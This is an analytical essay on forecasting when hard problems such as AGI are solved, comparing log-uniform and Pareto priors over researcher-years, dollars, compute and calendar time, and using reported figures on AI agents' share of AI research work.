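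A fast-growing company is only one part of a field, and its computers serve customers as well as researchers. Leading AI supercomputers offer a comparison that doesn't depend on one company's success. Epoch AI earlier estimated that their performance doubled every nine months and their purchase cost every 13 months. That is annual growth of 2.5-fold in compute and 1.9-fold in dollars, so compute per dollar rose by about a third each year. Under the illustrative rates, compute per dollar would have to rise 1.9-fold a year if all the money went on hardware.

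Compute now accounts for most of AI companies' expenses, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, so their total spending can't grow much more slowly than their compute spending for long. Growth of 30% is easier to believe for a field that spends most of its money on people.

A tenfold rise in dollars corresponds to a rise of 3.5 orders of magnitude in compute at the illustrative rates, but only 1.4 on the supercomputer figures. In AI, dollars and compute therefore grow at more similar rates than the worked examples suggest, while researcher-years grow much more slowly than either.

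Headcount already measures effort per year, since a thousand researchers supply a thousand researcher-years every year, but it is hard to decide whom to count. OpenAI calls every member of its research organisation a "researcher", including some people who build infrastructure or manage projects. A narrower definition would give a smaller number and perhaps a different growth rate.

Growth inside one company can also be a poor measure of growth in the field. The number of workweeks OpenAI contributed to safety and alignment research rose 77% between January and September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The company attributed the rise to new hires, staff who moved from other work, and the aftermath of a security incident in July. A hire from another laboratory increases OpenAI's headcount without increasing the worldwide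 total.

For a whole field, g depends on how many people enter research and how many leave, and training a researcher takes years. Growth of 10% a year is therefore a reasonable assumption, but it isn't backed by the kind of measurements that support the 2.5-fold growth of compute. A moderate error would still leave g much lower for researcher-years than for compute. If the number of researchers grew 30% a year, g would be 0.26 for researcher-years, less than a third of the figure for compute.

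### When AI systems do part of the research

All of this assumes that people supply the researcher-years. This is becoming less true in AI research, where companies now give many tasks to coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run code. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) measures the extent of this shift inside the company.

EconoTimes estimates that in October, agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, with no human help, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they assigned to the agents, so the rise can't be attributed to better agents alone.

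The median researcher's daily use of agents was worth $2,400 at list prices, and at the 90th percentile it was worth $23,000. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, after an elevenfold increase. According to OpenAI, the agents' total running time overtook human working time only in June, and by mid-August agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every workday by a human.

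If a day of agent work counted as a day of research, each OpenAI researcher would have supplied 6.7 researcher-days a day in October. That figure is surely too high, because running time measures activity, including every failed attempt. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026) instead estimates the share of research and development that AI performs. The Rundown AI reports that, by Anthropic's estimate, its model Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from under 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. The estimate weights tasks by human working time, and Claude provides some of the ratings.

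If people did the other 74%, AI led about 0.35 researcher-years of work for every researcher-year of human work. Dividing that by OpenAI's 3.1 agent workdays in the same month makes an agent's day worth about a tenth of a researcher's. The comparison mixes two companies and two definitions, so it gives only an order of magnitude.

Even at a tenth, AI labour soon dominates the growth of the measure. If a whole field used agents as heavily as OpenAI did in October, its agents would add 0.57 researcher-years to each human one. Suppose the human part grows 10% a year and the AI part grows 2.5-fold a year, in line with compute, and has always done so. AI then supplies most of the yearly flow after about eight months and most of the cumulative total after about three and a half years. The total's yearly growth starts at 15%, reaches 33% after two years and 2.1-fold after five, and approaches 2.5-fold.

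Counting an agent's day as a hundredth of a researcher's day instead of a tenth delays the point at which the AI part overtakes the human part by only 2.8 years, because the AI part takes that long to grow tenfold relative to the human part. The measure eventually reaches the same growth rate with either weight.

AI labour could also grow faster than compute. Li estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The estimate accounts for memory and communication between chips, which matter for running agents and which a count of operations omits. Companies can also devote more of their chips to research agents. OpenAI reports that median AI use in its research department, measured by the amount of text and code the AI produced, rose 56-fold between November 2025 and June 2026. No chip supply grew that fast, so most of the increase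 must have come from adoption and heavier use. That source of growth ends once agents are using all the chips the company can spare. After that, growth depends on more chips and more efficient models.

The main objection to adding agents' time to researchers' time is that the two may do different work. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the bottlenecks. If agents instantly did 80% of the work on every project and people had to do the rest, a researcher could finish five times as many projects, but adding more agents would not raise that number. In interviews described by The Rundown AI, OpenAI staff complained about the agents' research judgement and credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. They said that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce key insights for the later GPT-6.2 Astra,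 so the human share may be shrinking too.

There is less evidence about results than about use. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had access to internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Rundown AI. METR judged that help from AI probably explained most of the acceleration, but it had no controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Nearly doubling the pace is a large effect, but it is much smaller than agents' running hours would suggest if progress rose in proportion to labour.

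A forecaster can count only people's work, in which case researcher-years keep growing slowly but each one achieves more than the last. If the forecaster also counts agents' work, researcher-years grow at a rate set mainly by compute. The upper limit has to use the same definition. If it was set at ten million years of human work, an agent's work counts towards it only to the extent that it replaces a person's, and it replaces none on any part of the problem that agents cannot do.

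## Near-term chances in researchers, dollars and compute

The chance of a solution per year is approximately g/ln(y/z), the growth rate of total effort divided by the remaining range. If growth is steady, the formula gives the exact chance, as judged today, for each future year until effort reaches the limit.

### The same chance every year

If total effort grows at a steady rate g, it reaches ze^(gt) after t years. Putting that total into the failure formula gives:

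P(solved within t years, given failure up to now) = ln(ze^(gt)/z) / ln(y/z) = gt / ln(y/z)

The chance of a solution rises by the same amount each year, g/ln(y/z), until effort reaches the upper limit after ln(y/z)/g years. The rise is steady because the chance that a further researcher-year brings the solution is inversely proportional to the total worked so far, while the number of researcher-years worked each year is proportional to that total.

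Cotton-Barratt states the result for whole years. If funding grows by a fraction f each year, it rises from its current level z to the limit y after N = log(y/z)/log(1+f) years. The chance of solving the problem in each of those years is p/N, where p is the probability that it is solved before the limit. The post describes difficulty as spread "uniformly" between z and y, but the chance is constant only if the spread is uniform on a log scale. In the fusion illustration, p was 50% and the limit was a hundred times the resources spent so far. If those resources grew 10% a year, N would be 48 years and the chance 1.0% a year.

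This constant chance is what a forecaster would say today about each future year. It's not what the same forecaster would say later, after more failure. Someone who knows only that a bus will come within the hour gives each minute a chance of 1 in 60, but after 59 minutes of waiting is sure that it will come in the next one. In the same way, after t more years without a solution, the chance for the following year is:

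g / (ln(y/z) − gt)

The chance of a solution in the next year is 1 divided by the number of years left until effort reaches the limit. With four orders of magnitude remaining and researcher-years growing 10% a year, the limit is 97 years away and the chance is 1.0%. It would rise to 2.1% after 50 more years of failure and to 15% after 90.

The steep rise at the end happens because the forecaster is certain that the limit is high enough. In the fusion illustration, where p is 50%, 48 years of failure would raise the yearly chance only from 1.0% to 2.1%, because failure also lowers p.

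### One width, three forecasts

Now suppose that a forecaster assumes four orders of magnitude remain, whichever measure is in use.

| Effort measure | Growth per year | Chance per year, seen from today | Chance within ten years | Years until the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher-years | 10% | 1.0% | 10% | 97 |
| Dollars | 30% | 2.8% | 28% | 35 |
| Compute | 2.5-fold | 9.9% | 99% | 10 |

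The forecaster has gone from thinking a solution this decade unlikely to being almost sure of it, without learning anything about the problem.

Calendar time gives a lower figure still. If people have worked on the problem for 70 years and four orders of magnitude of time remain, so that the upper limit is 700,000 years, the chance of a solution within ten years is ln(80/70)/ln(10,000), or 1.4%. The earlier calendar example gave a higher chance than researcher-years because the forecaster kept the end date fixed. Here the forecaster fixes the remaining orders of magnitude instead, so the slowest-growing measure gives the lowest chance. That measure is elapsed time, which is growing by only 1.4% a year, and that percentage is falling.

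An error in the upper limit matters much less. If the limit in researcher-years is ten times too high, the ten-year chance should have been 14% instead of 10%, and if it is ten times too low, the chance should have been 8%. A forecaster's time is probably better spent choosing the measure than refining the upper limit.

### Three different opinions

The three forecasts reflect different beliefs about the problem, and converting each one into the other measures shows how much those beliefs differ. The table gives each upper limit as a multiple of the effort so far.

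| Belief | Limit in researcher-years | Limit in dollars | Limit in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four orders of researcher-years remain | 10,000 times | 10^11 times | 10^38 times |
| Four orders of dollars remain | 28 times | 10,000 times | 10^14 times |
| Four orders of compute remain | 2.6 times | 14 times | 10,000 times |

In the bottom row, this forecaster is certain that a problem still unsolved after 1,000 researcher-years will be solved before the total reaches 2,610. That conflicts with the forecaster's claim not to know the difficulty to within a factor of ten. Cotton-Barratt's test for that kind of ignorance allows no more than about 30% on any one factor of ten. The belief about dollars also fails the test when translated into researcher-years, since it puts 69% of the probability on the first tenfold increase.

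Someone could still have a good reason to hold the compute belief. If a computer search were going to settle a conjecture by checking cases, the number of mathematicians in the field would have little effect on when it finished. The forecaster would then be uncertain only about how much compute the search needed, and the narrow range in researcher-years would reflect how fast computers were being added. But to justify the belief this way, the forecaster has to know how people will solve the problem, so ignorance of its scale isn't enough.

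The top row passes the test in all three measures, but it implies an absurd amount of compute. 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* estimates that an AI training run in 2028 could use about 2 × 10^28 FLOP. Multiplying that by the top row's factor, about 10^38.5, gives roughly 6 × 10^66 FLOP. Even if each operation used only the minimum energy needed to erase one bit at room temperature, powering them all would take the Sun's entire output for more than a trillion years.

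The belief about researcher-years could still be right, since a problem might well need ten million of them. But a forecaster who accepts the top row should expect most of those researcher-years to come after growth in compute has slowed.

I suspect few people would accept any of the rows after reading all the way across. The compute belief gives too little weight to hard thinking, and the researcher-year belief gives almost none to a fast increase in computing power, even one that could make the problem much easier. A forecaster who dislikes both has an opinion about the problem that "four orders of magnitude" didn't capture.

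### If growth stopped today

All these figures depend on growth continuing. Suppose instead that the flow of effort stays at its present level from now on. Since that flow is gz a year, the total after s years is z(1 + gs), and the chance of a solution by then is:

ln(1 + gs) / ln(y/z)

| Effort measure | Ten-year chance if growth continues | Ten-year chance if growth stops | Years until the limit if growth stops |
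|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher-years | 10% | 7% | 105,000 |
| Dollars | 28% | 14% | 38,000 |
| Compute | 99% | 25% | 11,000 |

If effort continues at its present rate instead of growing, the chance of a solution within ten years falls by three quarters when effort is measured in compute, but by less than a third when it is measured in researcher-years. The faster a measure has been growing, the more its forecast relied on future growth. Ten more years of growth would multiply total compute about 9,500-fold, while ten years at the present rate would multiply it only 10-fold. Total researcher-years would increase 2.6-fold with continued growth and just under 2-fold at the present rate.

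Most of the loss in probability comes early. When effort is measured in compute, the chance of a solution, as seen from today, is 7.1% in the first year without growth, 4.2% in the second and 1.0% in the tenth. When effort is measured in researcher-years, the chance falls gradually from 1.0% in the first year to 0.5% in the tenth.

The gap between the measures also narrows, from nearly tenfold to 3.5-fold over the decade. With a constant flow, total effort is simply proportional to time, as if people had always worked at today's rate and had begun 1/g years ago. That is 10.5 years ago for researcher-years and 13 months ago for compute. The forecasts now differ only in how long ago this imaginary start was, and the difference matters less as the years pass. (The calendar forecast of 1.4% has the same form, with a start 70 years ago.)

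### Why a temporary boom concentrates probability

Many forecasters expect AI compute to keep growing very fast for now but to slow within a few years. If they are right, a log-uniform prior over compute can put a large part of the probability of a solution in those few years.

Suppose annual compute grows 2.5-fold a year for five years and then stays constant. Those five years cover almost half of the prior's four orders of magnitude, and covering the rest takes another 111 years. Seen from today, the chance of a solution is 50% in the first five years, 19% in the next five and 6.5% in the five after that. A forecaster who counts researcher-years, and expects them to keep growing 10% a year, gives each of these periods a 5% chance.

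80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, makes an argument of this kind about artificial general intelligence (AGI) in an article first published in March 2025 and updated in October 2026. It argues that powerful AI is most likely to arrive when the compute and labour going into AI are growing fastest, and that both should run into bottlenecks around 2030. If AI that can contribute to AI research has not arrived by 2028–2032, it writes, "the annual probability of its discovery decreases substantially". Because it expects growth to slow, 80,000 Hours rejects the common view that AGI is about equally likely to arrive in the next five years and in the five after that, which is the forecast a log-uniform prior gives when growth is steady.

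It describes the bottleneck in chip production in most detail. AI chips already take up about half of the most advanced manufacturing capacity, so their output can't keep growing for long by displacing phone chips. New factories need lithography machines from a single company, ASML, whose supply might support only 20% annual growth in chip output from 2029. With chips improving by 30% a year, compute would grow about 50% a year, compared with three- to fivefold a year recently.

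Other forecasters give similar reasons. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, a July 2026 interview, the Oxford researcher says a common error in AI forecasting is to assume that inputs will keep growing at the same rate. Companies achieved part of the early growth by spending more and redirecting existing chip capacity, and neither can go on indefinitely. Larger projects also take longer. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, Meta's Hyperion data centre has a lead time of four to five years, and a major upgrade to a chip factory takes about two. *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that repeating this decade's growth in pretraining compute would take until about 2050, unless AI becomes a transformative commercial success first. On a log-uniform prior in compute, that would spread one decade's worth of probability over about two decades.

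The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) puts the conclusion more strongly in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*. He argues that training compute cannot keep growing more than fourfold a year beyond this decade, and that the easy algorithmic discoveries will run out too. He writes, "It's either this decade or bust," though he adds that "bust" means a lower probability per year.

### How far the yearly chance falls

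80,000 Hours and Patel both describe what happens to the yearly chance of AGI if it has not arrived by the time growth slows. This chance is conditional on continued failure, so under steady growth it rises as less of the range remains. It falls only if growth slows enough to outweigh that rise.

The next table follows the example with four orders of magnitude of compute remaining. Compute grows 2.5-fold a year for five years. The yearly flow then either keeps growing at that rate, grows 50% a year, or stays constant. Each entry is the chance of a solution in that year, given that no one solved the problem earlier.

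| Year | 2.5-fold growth continues | Growth slows to 50% | Growth stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17% | 17% | 17% |
| 6 | 20% | 16% | 14% |
| 8 | 33% | 16% | 8% |
| 10 | 95% | 19% | 6% |

When growth slows to 50%, the yearly chance barely dips before rising again. Cumulative effort keeps growing faster than yearly effort for a few years, and by then failure has ruled out more than half of the prior's range. Only a complete stop in growth produces anything like the fall Patel describes.

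The fall is clearer if the remaining range is wider, because a few years of failure then use up a smaller share of it. With ten orders of magnitude of compute remaining, a slowdown to 50% takes the yearly chance from 4.7% in year 5 to 2.8% in year 10. But the wider range also lowers the chance of a solution during the five-year boom from 50% to 20%. So a forecaster who uses this prior can't easily combine a high chance of AGI this decade with a sharp drop in the yearly chance afterwards, unless growth almost stops.

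80,000 Hours' own rough figures fit this pattern. The article gives 40% to a fast scenario, in which transformative AI arrives within the next few years, 30% to a medium one, in which it arrives before 2036, and 30% to everything else. If the fast scenario covers the three years to the end of 2029 and the medium one covers the following six, the chance of arrival in a given year, as seen from today, falls from about 13% in the first period to 5% in the second. The yearly chance if transformative AI has not already arrived falls moderately, from about 16% to 11%. 80,000 Hours warns that its percentages can move by 25 points from one day to the next.

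*AI Timelines* describes how Daniel Kokotajlo and Ajeya Cotra both saw room for a boom in training compute, since companies could spend more on chips that were already available. Kokotajlo thought transformative AI would probably arrive before this room ran out, while Cotra thought it would probably arrive later, which made her forecast broader. With a log-uniform prior in compute, the chance of success during the boom is more than half only if the boom covers more than half of the remaining range, so the two could agree on every growth rate and still disagree about the upper limit of that range.

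### A model of the slowdown

The argument so far assumes that progress follows compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) offer a mechanism for this in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They forecast METR's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for the software tasks that AI agents complete with a 50% success rate.

In their model, the horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Researchers improve the algorithms by running experiments, which also take compute. As algorithms get better, further improvements become harder to find, so steady progress requires steady growth in experimental compute. The growth rate of algorithmic efficiency therefore settles at a constant multiple of the growth rate of experimental compute. If training and experimental compute grow at the same rate, halving that rate halves the growth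 rate of the horizon.

Using OpenAI's spending projections, Whitfill and colleagues found that agents would reach a one-month horizon in 2033 instead of 2029. With an 80% success rate required, the delay relative to the old trend was seven years, because that milestone is harder and more of the progress towards it has to happen after the slowdown.

A log-uniform prior spreads belief over many such milestones because we don't know at which one the problem will be solved. A slowdown doesn't delay the milestones that compute reaches before it starts, and it delays later ones more the further away they are. So the chance stays high during the boom and falls afterwards.

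The evidence for strict proportionality is limited. In two language model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, the logarithm of the horizon rose roughly in line with the logarithm of training compute, although it levelled off somewhat for the largest models. The forecast also assumes that the horizon doubles every seven months while compute keeps growing at its old rate. 80,000 Hours reports that the doubling time has been four months since 2024, which fits the model only if research compute also began to grow faster or some other input contributed.

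One input that could offset slower compute growth is research labour, which Whitfill and colleagues add in an appendix. If labour and compute contribute equally to algorithmic research, and the rate of algorithmic progress matches their combined growth, then under the illustrative growth rates, halving compute growth slows the horizon's growth by 48% instead of 50%. The offset is small because the number of researchers grows by only 10% a year. AI agents that replaced researchers could offset much more, but the main model excludes that possibility by treating compute as the only bottleneck on research.

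### Objections to the boom argument

The growth of compute matters much less in the forecast in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026). The post addresses people who think AGI will need a new idea as important as the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Nine years have passed since the transformer, so the post uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that a wait will last about as long again as it already has. This gives an even chance of a comparable idea within nine years and a 25% chance within three. For an advance as large as modern deep learning, which is 16 years old, there is a 25% chance within about five years.

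These figures match the time-invariant rule that Sevilla and Erdil applied to earthquakes. The chance of a transformer-sized idea in the next year is 10%, and it would fall gradually to 5% after ten more years without one, whatever happens to chip production. Astral Codex Ten adds that most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT were spent scaling up. Companies have now built the computers, so they could quickly apply a new idea found in 2030 at full scale.

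A log-uniform prior in total compute already gives some credit for this, because existing chips keep adding to the total after growth stops, which is why the no-growth example still has a 25% ten-year chance. But if progress depends on an idea that more chips wouldn't bring sooner, then compute is the wrong measure and there is no reason to assign extra probability to the boom. *Foom & Doom 1* goes further and predicts that a far more powerful and compute-efficient kind of AI will emerge suddenly. If that is right, the compute that today's methods would need is a poor guide to how much more is required.

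Astral Codex Ten's list of landmarks weakens the case for calendar time, though. The list includes neural networks in the 1950s, the multi-layer perceptron in 1967, deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots in 2022 and step-by-step reasoning in 2024. Four of the six date from 2010 or later, when both compute and the number of researchers were growing quickly, and none falls between 1967 and 2010. Hindsight may have favored recent advances, but the list still suggests that progress depends on effort. The post also argues that growing numbers of researchers offset the increasing difficulty of finding ideas, which is a reason to count researchers.

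80,000 Hours raises a different problem with its own forecast. AI companies could afford to expand chip factories and power plants if those were the only obstacles to trillions of dollars in revenue. Electricity is a small part of the cost of running AI, so they could pay two or three times as much for it. TSMC, which makes nearly all the leading AI chips, has spent only $150 billion on new capacity and equipment over five years.

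Growth would then depend partly on how close AI was to success. Useful but incomplete systems would pay for the next round of computers, so the boom would last longer if AGI was close. The formulas in this section assume that future growth is independent of difficulty. Dropping that assumption would move some of the probability from the distant future to the years just after the expected slowdown, because problems only slightly too hard to solve during the expected boom would be the most likely to prolong it.

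## Priors with no upper limit

Every forecast so far has needed an upper limit, y, and forecasters seldom have a good reason for choosing one value over another. Much of the disagreement between measures also came from assuming the same distance to the limit in researcher-years, dollars and compute. Dropping the limit is a possible solution to both problems.

Raising the upper limit indefinitely doesn't work, because the chance of a solution in the next doubling of effort shrinks towards zero. The forecaster would end up certain that no finite amount of effort was enough. A prior with no limit has to give less and less probability to later doublings, so that the total stays finite.

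### The Pareto prior

Suppose a forecaster wants a prior with no scale in it. The chance that effort doubles without success should then be the same whether people have spent ten researcher-years or ten million. More generally, the chance that total effort grows from z to cz without success should depend only on the factor c. Call this chance h(c). Growing by a factor of a and then by a factor of b is the same as growing by ab, so h(ab) = h(a)h(b). The only smoothly falling functions with this property are powers, h(c) = c^(−α), which gives:

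P(no solution by z′, given failure up to z) = (z/z′)^α

This is the Pareto prior. Its density is proportional to 1/D^(1+α). Setting α to zero gives the 1/D density of the log-uniform prior.

A larger exponent α makes the tail thinner. When α is 1, the next doubling of effort has a 50% chance of success and the next tenfold increase has a 90% chance. When α is 0.11, the chances are 7% and 22%, close to the 7.5% and 25% in the example with four orders of magnitude remaining. But the log-uniform prior in that example rules out a difficulty more than 10,000 times the effort so far, while a Pareto prior with α at 0.11 gives it a 36% chance.

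A Pareto prior passes Cotton-Barratt's 30% test for ignorance of scale only if α is below about 0.15, so α = 1, the value forecasters use most often, fails badly.

### A Pareto prior for AI

*Predicting AGI* (Fallenstein and Mennen, 2013) proposed a Pareto prior over the calendar time until researchers have a clear idea of how much more progress AGI needs, rather than the time until AGI itself. *New Paper*, an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quotes the paper's metaphor of predicting when a plane starts taxiing to the runway, not when it takes off. Forecasting this earlier moment avoids a weakness of the threshold model, which ignores visible progress, because until then researchers by definition have no clear view of how much progress remains.

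Three arguments have been given for the Pareto form. The first is from dimensional analysis. If the only known length of time is the time already spent, the forecast can depend only on the ratio of future time to past time. The second uses stable distributions, which keep their shape when independent copies are added. All of these except the normal distribution have power-law tails, so a project made of many steps of wildly varying length could have such a tail too. The third starts from Laplace's rule of succession, applied to an event with a constant but unknown chance per unit of time.

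An AI-generated abstract of the paper gives a 20% chance that the taxiing starts between 40 and 90 years after 2013. A Pareto prior with α at 1, counting from 1956, gives the same 20%. The abstract also gives a 13% chance for the first 30 years after 2013, but this prior gives 34%. No Pareto prior gives both 20% and 13%, so the 13% is probably a mistake.

According to MIRI, the paper concludes that a Pareto distribution calls for much more emphasis on short-term strategies than a less skewed distribution with the same median. If a problem has gone unsolved for 57 years, the Pareto prior with α = 1 has its median another 57 years away, but it still gives a 15% chance of a solution in the next ten years. A normal distribution with the same median and a standard deviation of 20 years gives less than a 1% chance over the same ten years.

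### Laplace's rule depends on the length of a trial

Laplace's rule, which gave the two seismologists different answers, starts from an even spread of belief over the probability of success per trial. Zabell (1989), in *The Rule of Succession*, shows that if the first n trials all had one outcome, the chance that the remaining trials up to the Nth have it too is:

(n + 1) / (N + 1)

Before any trial has taken place, n is zero, so the chance of N failures in a row is 1/(N + 1). In the report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson applies this to the first ten years of AI research. If a trial is two years, the decade holds five trials, and the chance of AGI within it is 1 − 1/6, or 83%. The chance rises to 1 − 1/11, or 91%, with one-year trials and to 1 − 1/121, or 99%, with one-month trials.

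These forecasts of the same event differ because the rule gives the first trial a 50% chance of success, however short the trial is. A forecaster who counts in months therefore assumes there was a 50% chance of AGI within the first month.

The difference shrinks as failures accumulate. After 70 years without success, the chance of success in the next ten is 12.2% with two-year trials, 12.3% with yearly trials and 12.5% with monthly ones. The choice of trial length matters most for new problems, which have no past failures to offset the optimistic starting estimate.

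### The time-invariant version

Sevilla and Erdil remove the dependence by making the trials infinitely short, an idea they credit to Eric Neyman. Suppose people have worked for T years without success, and cut each year into k trials. By Laplace's rule, the chance of no success in the next t years is (kT + 1)/(k(T + t) + 1). As k grows, the ones stop mattering and the chance approaches T/(T + t), the formula they applied to earthquakes. The chance of success is then:

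1 − 1/(1 + t/T)

This is a Pareto prior over time with α equal to 1.

The formula also follows from an unknown yearly rate of success, λ, but only with an extra assumption. Under the 1/λ prior, which doesn't depend on the unit of time, the chance of no success in the next t years after S successes in T years is (T/(T + t))^S. For an unsolved problem S is zero, so this chance is 1 however large t is, which means that a solution is certain never to come. This happens because the 1/λ prior puts unlimited weight on rates close to zero, and a record with no successes does nothing to rule them out.

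Sevilla and Erdil therefore add one virtual success, as if people had already seen the event once. This multiplies the prior by λ, which makes it flat. After T years of failure, the density over λ is Te^(−λT). For any given rate, the chance of no success in t more years is e^(−λt), and averaging over λ gives:

∫ Te^(−λT) e^(−λt) dλ = T/(T + t)

The 52% forecast for a large earthquake in Chile also relies on a virtual success. Time was measured from an earthquake, so that earthquake gave no information about the rate.

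The virtual success is a substantive, optimistic assumption because it makes low rates less likely. Adding half a success instead would give (T/(T + t))^0.5. Davidson found by simulation that, in general, the exponent α of a Pareto prior equals the number of virtual successes. Requiring the prior to be independent of units doesn't determine this number, because every power of λ keeps its shape under rescaling.

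Sevilla and Erdil offer a second reason for setting α to 1, based on a restricted form of Solomonoff induction, a theory of prediction that favours simple programs. They consider only programs that print k zeros and then ones forever. A standard encoding gives each program a weight of roughly 1/k², which matches the Pareto density with α equal to 1. The argument assumes that a one will eventually appear, just as the Pareto prior assumes that the problem has a solution. It also requires a choice of step length, whose effect disappears only after many steps.

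The time-invariant rule works poorly early in a project, as its designers warn. It gives a one-year-old field a 50% chance of success in its second year, the same chance it gives a 30-year-old field over its next 30 years. Davidson objects that people knew before they began that AGI would be hard, so the chance in the second year should have been much lower. Similarly, a one-month-old building is unlikely to come down within another month, because most buildings last longer than that.

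### The same exponent in four measures

After the repair, the forecast no longer depends on the unit, but it still depends on the effort measure. The next table gives the chance of a solution within ten years, assuming people have worked on the problem for 70 years and effort grows at the illustrative rates.

| Measure | Log-uniform, four orders remaining | Pareto, α = 1 | Pareto, α = 0.11 |
|---|---|---|---|
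| Calendar time | 1.4% | 12.5% | 1.5% |
| Researcher-years | 10% | 61% | 10% |
| Dollars | 28% | 93% | 25% |
| Compute | 99% | 99.99% | 64% |

With the lower exponent, dropping the upper limit lowers the forecast from 99% to 64% when effort is measured in compute. That is still more than six times the forecast when effort is measured in researcher-years.

When α is 1, the figures for researcher-years, dollars and compute equal the share of all past effort that people spent in the last ten years. This is because the chance of a solution by z′ is 1 − z/z′, or (z′ − z)/z′, where the numerator is the effort people will add between now and then and the denominator is the total they will have reached. The ten-year chance is therefore the share of that future total that the coming decade will supply.

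If total effort grows exponentially at a steady rate g, the latest decade always makes up the same share of the total, 1 − e^(−10g). The coming decade's share of the total at its end will therefore equal the last decade's share of today's total. These shares differ when effort is measured in calendar time, which grows linearly. After 70 years, the last ten make up 14.3% of the total, but the next ten will make up 12.5% of 80 years.

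If a forecaster sets α to 1, z/D is uniform between 0 and 1, meaning that the effort so far is equally likely to be any fraction of what the problem needs. This leaves only a 1% chance that people have done less than a hundredth of the work. When effort is growing 2.5-fold a year, even a problem with only a hundredth of the work done is about five years from being solved.

### Translating the exponent

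A Pareto prior can pass from one measure to another without changing the forecasts, as a log-uniform prior can. If one total grows by a factor of r while another grows by r^m, the chance of failure is r^(−α₁) in the first measure and r^(−mα₂) in the second. They agree when:

α₂ = α₁/m = α₁g₁/g₂

An exponent of 1 in researcher-years therefore corresponds to 0.36 in dollars and 0.10 in compute. With those exponents, the chance of a solution within ten years is 61% under all three measures.

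The average remaining range under a Pareto prior is 1/α in natural logarithms, so dividing α by m makes the average range m times as wide. Using α = 1 for both researcher-years and compute is therefore the same mistake as assuming four orders of magnitude in both. Laplace's rule gives α = 1 in any measure if the forecaster takes the limit of infinitely short trials in that measure, but the resulting priors contradict one another, so ignorance can't justify all of them. The mistake is easier to make with α than with orders of magnitude, because α has no units and Laplace's rule seems to supply the value 1 without any judgement about the problem.

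No choice of exponent makes a Pareto prior over effort agree with one over calendar time. If effort grows exponentially at rate g, a prior over effort with exponent α gives a chance of e^(−αgt) that the problem is still unsolved after t years. Under a prior over time, that chance falls much more slowly. If researcher-years grow by another four orders of magnitude over the next 97 years and α is 1, the chance that the problem is still unsolved at the end is 0.01% under a prior over researcher-years and 42% under a prior over time.

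### Three ways to define a research trial

Davidson compares three ways to define a trial in terms of research: one researcher-year, a 1% rise in the number of researchers working in a given year, or a 1% rise in cumulative researcher-years. The definitions differ in how much they discount extra work. With researcher-year trials, every researcher-year counts the same. With headcount trials, extra researchers within a year bring diminishing returns, but work in earlier years doesn't reduce the value of later work. With cumulative trials, each additional researcher-year counts for less as the total of past work grows.

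The table shows the results if headcount grows 10% a year. The last two columns give the chance of success in the next year after a long record of failure, using one virtual success and very fine trials.

| Trial | Number of trials each year | After 70 years | After 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One researcher-year | Grows 10% a year | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 1% rise in a year's headcount | Rises by the same amount each year | 2.8% | 0.2% |
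| 1% rise in the cumulative total | Stays the same | 1.4% | 0.1% |

Davidson rejects researcher-year trials because a forecaster who used them would be just as hopeful after a thousand years of failure, or a million. This objection is weaker than it sounds because a thousand years of 10% growth would multiply total researcher-years by about 10^41, which no population could supply. If headcount instead stayed flat from now on, the chance with researcher-year trials would also fall to 0.1% after a thousand years.

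The objection is stronger when stated in terms of effort. A forecaster who sets α to 1 gives the next tenfold increase in effort a 90% chance of success. After four tenfold increases have failed, the forecaster still gives the fifth a 90% chance. Four failures in a row at those odds should make the forecaster doubt that α is 1.

Davidson also objects to how researcher-year trials distribute probability before work begins. With one virtual success and a low chance on the first trial, the chance of a solution by the time effort reaches z is z/(b + z), where b is the median difficulty. That puts 80% of the probability between b/9 and 9b, a range of less than two orders of magnitude, and 52% within the factor of ten centered on the median. If effort grows 10% a year, it crosses the 80% range in 46 years. This concentrates probability in certain decades, which is hard to defend for someone who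 claims not to know how difficult the problem is.

Davidson prefers cumulative trials, partly because they fit a standard economic model of research. They can also be seen as a Pareto prior whose exponent is unknown. For a fixed α, the chance that effort grows by a factor of c without success is e^(−α ln c). This has the same form as a constant yearly rate, with ln c in place of time and α in place of λ. If the forecaster starts with a flat belief about α and begins counting when cumulative effort is z₀, the earlier integral gives:

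P(no solution by z′, given failure up to z) = ln(z/z₀) / ln(z′/z₀)

Each failed doubling is now evidence that α is small, so the forecaster who was wrong four times in a row becomes less hopeful.

Of the priors in this section, this one depends least on the choice of effort measure. Under steady growth, ln(z/z₀) is gT and ln(z′/z₀) is g(T + t), so the growth rate cancels in their ratio, leaving T/(T + t). If the count starts at the same date in every measure, researcher-years, dollars and compute all give a 12.5% chance of a solution in the next ten years, as calendar time does.

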